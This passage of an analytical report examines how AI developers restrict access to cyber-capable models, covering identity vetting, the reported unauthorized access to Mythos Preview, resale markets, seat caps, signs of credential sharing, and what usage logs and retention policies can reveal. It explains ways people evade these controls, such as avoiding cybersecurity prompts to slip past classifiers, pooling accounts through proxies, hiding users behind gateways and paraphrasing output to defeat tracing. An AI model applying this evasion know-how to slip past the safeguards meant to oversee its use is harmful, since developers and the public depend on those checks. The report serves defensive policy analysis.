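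Anthropic responds that Persona holds the images, encrypts them, and must delete them within limits that Anthropic sets. By contract, Persona may use the data only for verification and to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic also promises not to train models on it. These rules limit how many copies exist and for how long, but a vendor can still be breached, as Discord's was. OpenAI also uses Persona to verify organizations, so a single breach at Persona could affect applicants to both programs.

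A developer could avoid collecting applicants' documents by accepting a proof of eligibility instead. A government office or certification body would check the applicant once and give her a signed digital credential. Her phone could then prove to the developer that she holds a valid credential, for example as a certified tester over 18, without revealing her name or birth date. Anthropic currently refuses digital and mobile IDs, which rules out one obvious way to do this.

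Such proofs make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a leak. A developer that doesn't know a user's name cannot sue her, and may not recognize her when she applies again after a ban. A credential can let the developer recognize her by generating the same pseudonym each time she deals with it. To make lawsuits possible, the issuer could keep her name and disclose it only under a court order, though its records would then become a target. This arrangement would suit individuals applying for Defense Access better than firms applying for Red Team Access, because a firm's public name and record are much of the evidence that reviewers have.

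## Shared credentials and unvetted users inside vetted organizations

Developers vet an organization and the person who applies on its behalf, but other people or scripts may send the requests. When the bank applies for CVP Red Team Access, its administrator verifies her identity and the bank's registration. Up to 75 people may use the access. Anthropic asks an in-house red team for its name, lead and approximate headcount, but Anthropic's published list of evidence does not include a roster. The bank is allowed to add only members of that team, but Anthropic has little to check a new user's name against.

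Someone the developer never checked can gain access to the model in several ways, and different measures help against each. One way is to steal a credential. A phishing-resistant login makes this harder, and the owner will report the theft once she notices it. An analyst who lends her login to a friend will touch the security key whenever the site requires it, and if the developer calls to check, she will say that the requests were hers. A reseller does the same for money and for many strangers at once, and the account holder may be a company that exists only on paper. The bank can also give a seat to a genuine team member whom nobody outside the bank has checked. This breaks no rule and isn't a leak, but the developer is then trusting the bank's judgment about people.

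The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview across the roughly 40 companies Anthropic had approved, and he considered a leak nearly inevitable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Suppose each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lending out access in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% with 50 users and about 86% with 2,000, even though each user is equally trustworthy in both cases.

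### The Mythos Preview case

The best-known access leak so far began on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. The report relied on one unnamed person, who feared reprisal, and on documents Bloomberg had seen. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes the claim more credible.

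According to a Bloomberg account quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the unauthorized users met in a Discord channel devoted to finding unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's source had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through contract work evaluating the company's models. The group guessed where Mythos Preview was hosted from what it knew about Anthropic's other models, including information exposed in a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. The source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not do damage, and that it could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

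Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence that the reported access affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*, Anthropic also said that the environment was a contractor's development system for outside vendors, separate from the systems paying customers use. Anthropic did not publicly confirm the group's size, how long the group had access, or its claim about other models.

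Nothing public suggests that Anthropic's own monitoring found the group. Anthropic's statement referred to a report of access, and the public learned of the access because a member talked to a journalist. To avoid detection, the group avoided cybersecurity prompts and gave the model harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. A classifier designed to detect attacks is unlikely to flag such requests, so catching the group would have required noticing who was sending them.

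The outcome of the investigation is unclear. As of late April, according to VKTR, Anthropic had not said whether it knew how the group got in or whether it had revoked the group's access. In June, AI Pulse's *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026), a brief summary of an article in The Verge, stated that the group had access for two weeks before being cut off. Two weeks from April 7 is April 21, the day Bloomberg published, so Anthropic may have cut off access only after Bloomberg contacted it. A brief summary is weak evidence for this, and Anthropic does not appear to have published its own findings.

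If Bloomberg's account is right, the leak happened because the contractor's valid login allowed too much, so stronger login security would not have stopped it. Someone with permission to evaluate some Anthropic models could apparently reach one that Anthropic was withholding from nearly everyone and share it with friends. Approving each person separately for each model would have made this much harder. Vendors can easily fall outside such rules because they work for the developer and never apply as customers. CVP now addresses a similar problem on the customer's side. A company that relies on outside testers cannot add them to its own access, and Anthropic tells the testing firm to submit its own application.

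### Did a China-linked group have access?

Lindner guessed from the Discord case that China must already have gained access too. Two months later, the US government reportedly had a similar suspicion. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), in the news outlet Semafor, cited one unnamed person as saying that this suspicion was part of the reason for the government's June order restricting Anthropic's strongest models. Albergotti could not establish which group was suspected, how it had gained access to Mythos, or how the White House had learned of it.

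Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the order. This conflicts with the reported motive but leaves open whether anyone in China had used the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly attributed the order instead to Anthropic's refusal to fix a way around the safeguards of its public model, Fable 5. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced in Willison (2026).

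Suspicion later centered on SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, SK Telecom received access through Project Glasswing in early June, about a week before the order. The alleged Chinese ties were mainly a joint venture and a $1 billion investment involving the Chinese phone company China Unicom, both of which had ended years earlier, along with a remaining stake of about $17 million and small operations in China. SK Telecom denied any improper ties. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 20% chance that a China-linked organization had meaningful access before the order, a judgment based on public reports that adds no new evidence.

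If the suspected Chinese access leak involved only SK Telecom, nobody shared a credential. Anthropic approved the company, and the dispute is about whether it should have. The public evidence for a leak is therefore much weaker than in the Discord case, where a journalist watched someone use the model.

### How resale markets work

The evidence is much better for the resale of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but many developers there use it through what they call transfer stations, which are servers outside China that forward a customer's request to Anthropic from an account that looks legitimate and send back the answer. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the trade in *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, drawing on public discussions, informal conversations and desk research. She cautions that much of her evidence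 is circumstantial and that nobody has independently verified some of her claims.

Qian found that few participants run the whole business. Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, and others supply foreign phone numbers and payment cards. The operator of the transfer station combines the accounts into a pool, spreads requests across them and replaces accounts before Anthropic flags them. Programmers, companies and smaller resellers buy access to the pool, often for about a tenth of the official price. If Anthropic bans an account, the operator can resume service within hours.

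Part of the discount comes from splitting flat-rate subscriptions. An operator pays $200 a month for a plan meant for one heavy user and sells shares of it to several people. Other accounts run on free trial credit, university discounts or stolen credit cards. Some operators also cheat customers by passing requests to a cheaper model. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, whom Qian cites, audited 17 such services. A model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real one. A reseller who advertised Mythos might therefore be selling another model, so the advertisement alone would be poor evidence of a leak. Operators can also keep every prompt and answer, and some Chinese developers told Qian that selling these records is the real source of profit, though she could not verify how common that is.

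Identity checks make the trade more expensive but don't end it. Qian describes agents who travel to poorer countries and recruit people to pass the checks in person. In an earlier black market for iris scans, such identities sold for under $30. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* describes resellers who set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service.

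Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the market's size. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. DT Next, citing the South Korean newspaper The Chosun, reports tens of thousands of such businesses across China but doesn't explain how they were counted.

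Anthropic's own figures concern large campaigns to collect answers for training other models. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports Anthropic's allegation that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could match, so a limit on each account's usage would have missed such a campaign. Anthropic has to find what the accounts have in common, such as payment details or similar prompts.

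These reports describe access that anyone in a supported country can buy, and none of them documents the sale of a CVP or Daybreak seat. Mass resale would also be less practical at the higher tiers. Losing a cheap account matters little to a reseller, but Red Team Access takes weeks and a record of security work to obtain, and every extra customer adds to the risk of losing it. Selling to one rich buyer makes more sense. Defense Access is more exposed to the existing trade, because an individual with a paid plan, a passport and a plausible description of their security work can get it within days. Someone recruited by an identity broker could show a genuine passport and also pass the selfie check.

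### Seat caps and role controls

CVP limits its two higher tiers to 75 users per organization for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. If each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lending out access in a year, as in the illustration above, the chance that at least one user does so is about 7% in a group of 75 and about 2.5% in a group of 25. The caps don't change how likely each user is to lend out access, but they keep a single approval from giving a whole company access.

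In Claude Console, every administrator of the organization counts toward the cap, whether or not they use the model. Otherwise a company could get around the cap by making everyone an administrator. A bank with ten administrators has 65 of its 75 Red Team seats left for testers, or 15 of its 25 Specialized seats. A company with 26 administrators cannot use Specialized Access in that organization until it removes an administrator.

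If the organization exceeds its cap by even one person, all its workspaces lose CVP access until it is back within the limit. This gives administrators a strong reason to watch the count, but it also penalizes harmless mistakes. An IT employee who appoints a new administrator could shut out the red team in the middle of a test. A full roster also makes it tempting to share logins. If a 76th tester joins, lending him a colleague's login is quicker than deciding who should give up a seat, and the official count stays at 75.

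Defense Access has no default cap, but Enterprise and Console customers can limit it to certain roles or workspaces, and Anthropic advises them to leave out employees who do no security work. Team plans don't have this option. Once Anthropic approves a company on a Team plan, every user on the plan gets Defense Access automatically. Anyone the company adds later, such as a new hire in accounting, gets it too, without a check by Anthropic.

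OpenAI's rules for Daybreak rely on roles and projects, and its onboarding guide sets no maximum number of users. Reduced refusals are off by default. For people who sign in to ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the owner of the company's workspace turns them on for chosen users and groups. For programs, an organization owner must turn them on for a specific project, and the project's manager cannot. This keeps a team from giving itself access. However, both companies let administrators assign access to groups, so a customer that adds someone to a group for another reason may unintentionally give them the restricted model.

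OpenAI's ban on serving outsiders through Daybreak would cover both a transfer station and a security product that forwards its users' questions, but the ban is hard for OpenAI to enforce. According to the guide, "approved users or services" reach the model with a key that belongs to the project, so OpenAI can tell from the key which project a request came from but not who wrote it.

### Signs that several people share an account

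Developers can look for signs that more than one person is using a login. The best-known sign is impossible travel. If an account signs in from London and then from Singapore an hour later, its owner would have had to travel nearly 11,000 kilometers in that hour. The usual innocent explanation is a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the user appears to be there. Security researchers use VPNs routinely.

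Switching between devices is another sign that people are sharing an account. A site can recognize a browser by details such as its version, screen size and time zone, or by a cryptographic key stored on the machine. An analyst who replaces her laptop changes device only once, but an account that switches back and forth between four machines probably has several users, unless the analyst runs test machines, as many do.

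Overlapping sessions are weaker evidence of credential sharing than they used to be, because an analyst can now leave one AI agent examining a program for hours while she asks another about something else. Simultaneous requests from one account are therefore ordinary. Prompts typed by hand in different cities at the same moment would still stand out, since one person can't type in two places at once.

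A developer can also compare an account's activity with its past activity. Suppose an analyst has worked on Windows malware during London office hours for six months. If her account also becomes busy every night, with prompts in another language, someone else may be using it, or she may have joined an international investigation. None of these signs proves sharing on its own. Suspending accounts after a single alarm would mostly affect people who travel, change laptops or work odd hours. A sensible first response is therefore to ask for a fresh login with the security key, which stops a thief who holds only a stolen session, but not a friend who sits next to the analyst or dictates prompts to her over the phone.

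Neither company publishes which of these signs it uses for its restricted tiers. In *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, Anthropic's spokesperson Michael Aciman mentions only "a range of evolving detection systems", including identity verification, and efforts to disrupt proxy networks. Secrecy makes sense because a reseller who knew the signs could avoid them, but it also keeps outsiders from judging how much sharing the companies catch.

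### How a corporate gateway hides sharing

Suppose the bank's twelve testers type their questions into an internal web page the bank has built, instead of logging in to Anthropic. A server behind the page, called a gateway, forwards every question under a single service account. Companies have good reasons to do this, such as controlling spending, stripping out customer data and keeping their own records in one place. But the bank lets anyone on its network open the page, and a programmer in another department starts using it to write exploits for a friend.

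Every sign of sharing disappears. All requests come from the same server, so the location and device never change. The server always handles several conversations at once, so overlapping conversations don't indicate sharing. The account's work pattern already mixes twelve people's habits, so a thirteenth person's barely change it. The login is valid, the internet address is on the approved list, and the number of seats in use has not changed. Anthropic sees the bank's service account doing the security work it approved.

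A transfer station works the same way, except that its users are strangers who pay for access. A developer may be unable to tell from traffic alone whether a customer is a bank that is careless with its credentials or a reseller with a convincing front company.

The bank can identify the programmer if its gateway makes each person log in and records who sent what. It could also tag every request with a code that stands for one employee without revealing the name. Anthropic could then count how many people use the account, look for unusual behavior by each of them, and ask the bank who is behind a particular code if an exploit leaks. Both companies could require such codes for their higher tiers, with little extra work for customers that already keep these records. The codes would expose the careless bank's extra user, but a dishonest customer could give twenty strangers the same code, and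 their requests would again appear to the developer to come from one very active analyst.

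## What usage logs can reveal about a leak

A usage log records who used a model, when, and what they asked for and received. If an exploit leaks from the bank, the developer's log may be the only evidence linking it to a request. Developers can use logs to spot misuse as it happens or to trace a leaked file to the request that produced it. Tracing is more promising for leaks, provided that the records still exist and the leaker hasn't rewritten the file.

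### What a log contains

Some entries describe the account and the session. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* lists the user's ID, email address, IP address, and browser or program. For an automated request, the entry identifies the API key instead. Other parts of the log contain the prompts, the model's answers and its tool calls, which are the actions an AI agent takes through other software. If an analyst tells an agent to upload an exploit to a file-sharing site, the tool call records the upload.

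Developers also need to record who reads the log, because an employee could leak the finished exploits stored in it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* promises that only a few approved reviewers can open retained conversations, and that they cannot alter the record of their access. Some customers can get a copy of these access records. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, each entry gives the message, the team that viewed it and a reason such as a safety review, but not the employee's name. Automated scans leave no entry. A bank with these records could check whether anyone at Anthropic had opened an exploit before it leaked.

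Investigators can easily misread a log. In Anthropic's activity records, "viewed" means that an app loaded a chat, sometimes in the background, not that a person looked at it. Some entries under a user's name come from processes that Anthropic runs on her behalf. Customers may also have less data than the developer, because the compliance records Anthropic offers them leave out prompts and answers from the Claude Platform, its service for programmers. A bank that wants a copy has to save the traffic itself, for instance at its gateway.

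### Finding the request behind a leaked file

If the analyst forwards an exploit unchanged, the developer can search its stored outputs for the same text. The model rarely writes a long program the same way twice, so a long exact match is strong evidence. A match on a few standard lines is weak evidence, because many customers will have received them.

An exact search fails once someone rewords the text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed searching for similar outputs instead. The developer stores everything its model writes, compares a suspicious text with every stored output, and declares a match if the closest one is similar enough. They tried two measures of similarity. One counts shared words, giving rare words more weight. The other turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers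 that represents its meaning, and compares the vectors.

In their largest test, Krishna and colleagues used two databases of 15 million AI-written passages each, one based on books and the other on Wikipedia. They had another model paraphrase 2,000 passages and set the threshold so that 1% of human-written texts would match by mistake. The word-based search detected 97.3% of the paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of the Wikipedia ones. With a million passages in each database, it detected 98.3% and 90.0%, so a bigger log makes the search somewhat harder. The length of the text matters much more. The search found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when the text was 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and it worked well only from about 50 tokens, so it would be no use against an eight-word hint.

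These results are limited evidence that a developer could trace a leak, because the test measured only whether a text resembled anything the model had written. It counted a success even if the closest match was the wrong passage, whereas a leak investigator has to find the right customer. If two banks ask about the same flaw in the same library, they may get similar explanations, and the search will return both. A developer that checked 1,000 unrelated texts at a 1% false positive rate would also get about ten false matches, and Krishna and colleagues considered 1% probably too high for practical use. They also warned that models sometimes repeat text from their training data, so a stored output may match a leaked file because both copied the same public source.

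Heavier rewriting weakens the method. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, reports that five rounds of paraphrasing can reduce the accuracy of such searches by 75%, though it was unclear whether the rewritten texts still meant the same thing. Someone who rewrites an exploit can run it to check whether it still works.

Krishna and colleagues tested only prose, so their detection rates do not carry over to code. Renaming everything in a program removes many of the words that a word-based search relies on, but the program still has to perform much the same steps. Software that universities use to catch copied programming homework compares structure for this reason. A search built for code could do the same, although similar structure would not rule out independent work.

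Even a correct match identifies only a request and the account that made it. The analyst may have saved the exploit in a folder her whole team can open, or a thief may have taken it from her laptop. The developer can tell the bank where to start looking, but the bank needs its own records of who opened the file.

### Why most alerts are false

Anthropic stores requests partly to compare them. It gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through, where each attempt may look harmless by itself. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some misuse is spread over several sessions and accounts. This kind of monitoring is suited to detecting access leaks and distillation.

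Usage monitoring is much less useful for finding the few vetted users who leak. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people have restricted access and ten of them leak. The developer's monitoring flags 80% of leakers and 1% of everyone else. That gives eight correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 7% of alerts are right. Although the monitoring is quite accurate about each person, most alerts are false because honest users outnumber leakers by almost a thousand to one.

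Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about ten false alerts, and 44% of alerts would be correct. The developer could also run a second test on everyone the first one flagged. If the second test had the original error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, both tests would flag about six leakers and one honest user, and nearly four leakers would be missed. In practice the mistakes are often related, because one innocent habit, such as using a VPN, can trigger several alarms.

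### What never reaches the log

The assumed 80% detection rate is also generous. The bank's analyst may request an exploit for an authorized test, use it in that test, and send a copy to a friend a week later. Her prompts, working hours and login would look no different from an honest colleague's. If the monitoring flags leakers like her no more often than other users, an alert is not evidence of leaking.

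The developer's log doesn't record the leak itself, whether she copies the file, photographs her screen or describes the exploit in conversation. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* says the company's records leave out anything on a user's computer that is never sent to Anthropic. The bank may notice a large file leaving its network, but a photograph or a conversation leaves no trace there.

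### Leaks that surface after the records are gone

Anthropic automatically deletes prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models after the 30-day minimum, unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. If the analyst receives an exploit on day 0 and Anthropic deletes the record on day 30, no one can search that record if the exploit appears in an attack on day 90.

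Delays this long are realistic. In the 2012 Microsoft case, someone compiled the leaked program in November and it became public the following March. If a model had written that program under a 30-day rule, the developer would have deleted the original about three months before anyone knew of a leak.

The exception for flagged content probably won't preserve the records of a leaker who did legitimate work. Automated systems flag requests that look harmful, but an authorized red team's request for an exploit is supposed to look normal. The records most likely to be kept are therefore those of suspicious users.

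Anthropic keeps activity records for six years once a customer has turned on its compliance service. On day 90, these records could show which of the bank's testers had signed in during a particular week and from where, but they don't contain prompts or answers. They might narrow the list of suspects without linking any of them to the file.

### Keeping fingerprints instead of text

A developer could delete the text on schedule but keep a fingerprint of each output, along with the account and the time. The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to a long, unpredictable text. The common SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for 15 million outputs would fit in less than half a gigabyte. On day 90, the developer would hash the leaked file and look for a match in its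 list.

Changing a single character of an output completely changes its hash, so hashing whole outputs catches only a leaker who passes one on complete and unedited. The developer could recognize partly edited copies by hashing many short, overlapping pieces of each output. But shorter pieces are easier to guess, and anyone who obtained the list of hashes could use it to test guesses about a customer's code.

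The developer could also keep vectors, which survive rewording better than hashes do. Krishna and colleagues found them less reliable than comparing the words. In a test with 9,000 answers from three models, word-based search found 95.2% of one model's most heavily paraphrased answers, while vector search found 75.4%. However, word-based search requires the developer to keep the text or something close to it. Vectors also retain some of the text's meaning, so they could still cause harm if stolen.

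After deleting the text, the developer could report that a hash matches but could no longer show the prompt or explain why the customer had wanted the exploit. If the bank had saved its own copy of the exchange, the developer could hash the saved answer and confirm that it was genuine. Keeping hashes for a year or two seems worthwhile because it costs very little and would expose a careless leaker, though not one who rewrites the exploit. A hidden mark in the output could also help after the text is deleted, if it survived the rewriting.

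### Showing that nobody changed the log

An accused customer may reply that the developer or an intruder altered the log. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, usually by linking the entries with hashes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the logging program hashes each new entry together with the previous entry's hash. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the hashes from the beginning and looks for the first mismatch, which shows where the log was edited.

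Whoever controls the whole log could edit an entry and recompute every later hash, leaving a consistent forgery. The operator therefore has to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, so that a forged log would not match the hash the outsider holds. Large logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so that an auditor can confirm one entry without reading the rest. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

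Anthropic offers some customers a beta version of this type of log, which records its employees' access to their data. Customers can verify on their own machines that Anthropic has not removed or changed an entry. These checks cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded or show that an entry was true when it was written. They also work only if someone runs them, and transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often run only some of the checks and assume they have verified everything.

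*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the user and the developer both sign the record of their conversations. Each exchange goes into a chain of hashes, and both parties sign a single hash that covers the whole account. Neither could later change an exchange and pass off the new version as the signed one. If the user deletes a conversation, the system keeps a hash of its earlier state. In a prototype, the extra data added 0.9% to the storage for a 21-kilobyte text, and the main cryptographic operations took a few milliseconds at most. A signature would still identify only the account's key, so a friend who borrowed an analyst's login would sign as the analyst.

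### When the suspect keeps the log

Many companies prefer not to leave their prompts with an AI developer. Anthropic planned to introduce Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from fall 2026, allowing customers to store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still look for misuse but send their alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic's announcement.

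This works well if the bank is investigating one of its own analysts, because the bank wants to find her, knows what her job was and can compare the log with its building and network records. The log is weaker evidence if the bank itself is the suspect, because the bank could delete or edit entries, or hand over only the ones that help its case. Even an honest bank would have trouble proving that it had done none of this. A developer that wants to blame a customer could likewise forge an entry in its own log.

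The developer could make up for much of this by hashing each answer as it sends it and keeping the hash, while the bank keeps the text. If the bank later presented an altered exploit, the hashes would not match. If the bank presented nothing, the developer could still show that it had sent an answer, when, and to which account. But it could not show what the answer said, and the bank might have deleted the text under an ordinary retention policy long before anyone suspected a leak.

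## Retaining logs versus keeping defenders' code confidential

Companies have good reason not to let an AI developer keep their prompts. Suppose a bank sends a model the source code of its payment software and asks it to look for flaws. The model returns a list of unpatched flaws, perhaps with an exploit for each. A thief who stole the developer's log would get the code, the flaws and the exploits together, possibly for many customers at once, whereas someone who stole only the code would still have to find the flaws.

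The danger of retaining logs depends partly on how quickly customers patch the flaws the model finds. If the developer keeps logs for 30 days and the bank takes 60 days to patch each flaw, every flaw in the logs is still unpatched. If the bank takes ten days and finds flaws at a steady rate, about a third are still unpatched.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. A thief who breaks in later finds none of the defenders' code, but the developer also has no text to search if an exploit leaks. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disagreed over whether they could safely offer ZDR on their strongest models. By November both were introducing a compromise in which the customer keeps the log and automated systems check it for misuse.

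### The argument for keeping logs

Anthropic's original case for retention had three steps:

1. Some misuse shows only when someone compares many requests.
2. Comparing requests requires stored content.
3. The developer therefore has to hold that content.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that some misuse is visible only across multiple requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question alone could come from a defender. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organizations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen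 credentials between sessions.

This evidence comes from the developers themselves, and their announcements don't include figures for how many attacks they caught this way after single-request checks missed them. OpenAI's agreement still carries some weight because the company was promoting ZDR and would have gained from claiming that single-request checks were enough.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behavior over time unless it retains something from earlier. But it may not need the full text of each request. A count of blocked requests would expose a user who tries hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt. In Houze's example, labeling each conversation with the target company and type of question might be enough to link the two.

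Labels work only for patterns the developer thought of in advance. If the developer learns of a new kind of attack on day 20, it needs the earlier text to find out who has already tried that attack. The text also helps a reviewer clear an innocent customer. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) lists reducing false positives among Anthropic's reasons for retention.

None of this establishes that 30 days is the right period. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), Anthropic argued only for "a meaningful period of time". The Stack reports that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour". A week of logs might therefore be enough to detect much of it, but a patient attacker could evade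 even a 30-day window by spreading requests over two months.

Monitoring software has to read the content, but it can do that in the customer's storage. The conclusion that the developer must hold the content therefore doesn't follow from the rest of the argument.

### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic finished an internal report on March 29 about how changing its data retention could improve its safeguards. On June 9 it began keeping prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, including the public Fable 5, for 30 days. The rule overrode zero-data-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated, and Forrester found no way to opt out. Anthropic did not impose a similar rule on its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

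Many customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that companies such as Microsoft restricted their internal use of the models. Regulated firms told Anthropic that they understood the security argument but could not easily accept Anthropic holding the data. They would have to notify their own customers and update contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so an Anthropic employee could not simply review a flagged conversation.

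In an August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic had called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but warned that the policy could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead committed the company to keep offering ZDR. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. The next day, Douglas wrote that Anthropic had arrived at "the same solution".

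Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use the public Fable models with ZDR. Willing's headline suggests that Anthropic dropped the retention requirement for Mythos too, but Anthropic lists only Fable models in this temporary exemption, and only for a customer's own internal business applications. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential. Anthropic could reply that Fable blocks more dangerous cyber requests than Mythos does, so running it without a log carries less risk.

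### What customers can choose now

EFS entered public beta on November 23, 2026. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that it covers Mythos and Fable and still requires customers to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). The table shows the options for business customers in late November.

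| Models | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Anthropic or the cloud provider keeps content for at least 30 days | EFS for eligible customers |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Same as for Mythos | EFS, or temporary ZDR, for eligible customers |
| OpenAI models used through its programming interface | OpenAI may keep content in abuse-monitoring logs, normally for up to 30 days | ZDR with OpenAI's approval; Private Safety Processing as it rolls out |

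Diario TI's *OpenAI busca detectar riesgos entre sesiones sin exponer el contenido empresarial* (2026) notes that some functions don't support OpenAI's ZDR and that OpenAI may declare particular models ineligible. Vetted red teams most need to know whether Daybreak's specialized cyber models qualify, but the August announcement does not specify this.

Outsiders also have little technical detail for judging these systems. OpenAI promised a white paper on Private Safety Processing for September, but it is unclear whether the company has published it. Anthropic has a white paper on its retained data. According to Forrester, it covers the protections for that data and when Anthropic keeps it beyond 30 days.

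### How customer-held logs work

With EFS, the bank's analyst sends her code to the model and gets an answer as usual. The system then moves the exchange into the bank's own cloud storage, under the bank's keys, and promptly deletes the temporary copy. Software made by Anthropic occasionally runs 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of an attack. If the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs these safeguards and the data stays in the provider's environment.

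When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that this record contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers. The bank's security team reviews the transcripts and has seven days to respond to Anthropic. Anthropic receives an alert and other monitoring metadata but cannot open the conversations.

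Reports conflict on what the bank's team can read. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the stored records are in a protected format the customer's own staff cannot read directly. Both accounts could be right if the bank keeps a second, readable copy of its traffic and looks up the ID numbers there. A bank without such a copy might struggle to investigate its own alerts.

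EFS also does not cover files uploaded through a separate service, the results of batch jobs, or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. A security team that uploads its whole codebase through that service, or scans it in overnight batches, would need to check where those records go.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works similarly. Content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and OpenAI is developing a second option that stores it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to take action against the customer, who may then share the content to appeal.

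That signal may be of little use for judging vetted users. An authorized red team routinely asks for exploits, as would a thief using its login, so both could produce alerts of the same category and severity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had not explained how the system would handle false positives. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges of such designs.

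The customer also has to trust the scanner, because software must decrypt a conversation before examining it. OpenAI is testing another system, Private Inference, that would hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model processes them. It runs the model in isolated hardware that restricts access to its data. This would protect the bank's code better, but OpenAI would still depend on the bank for evidence about a leak.

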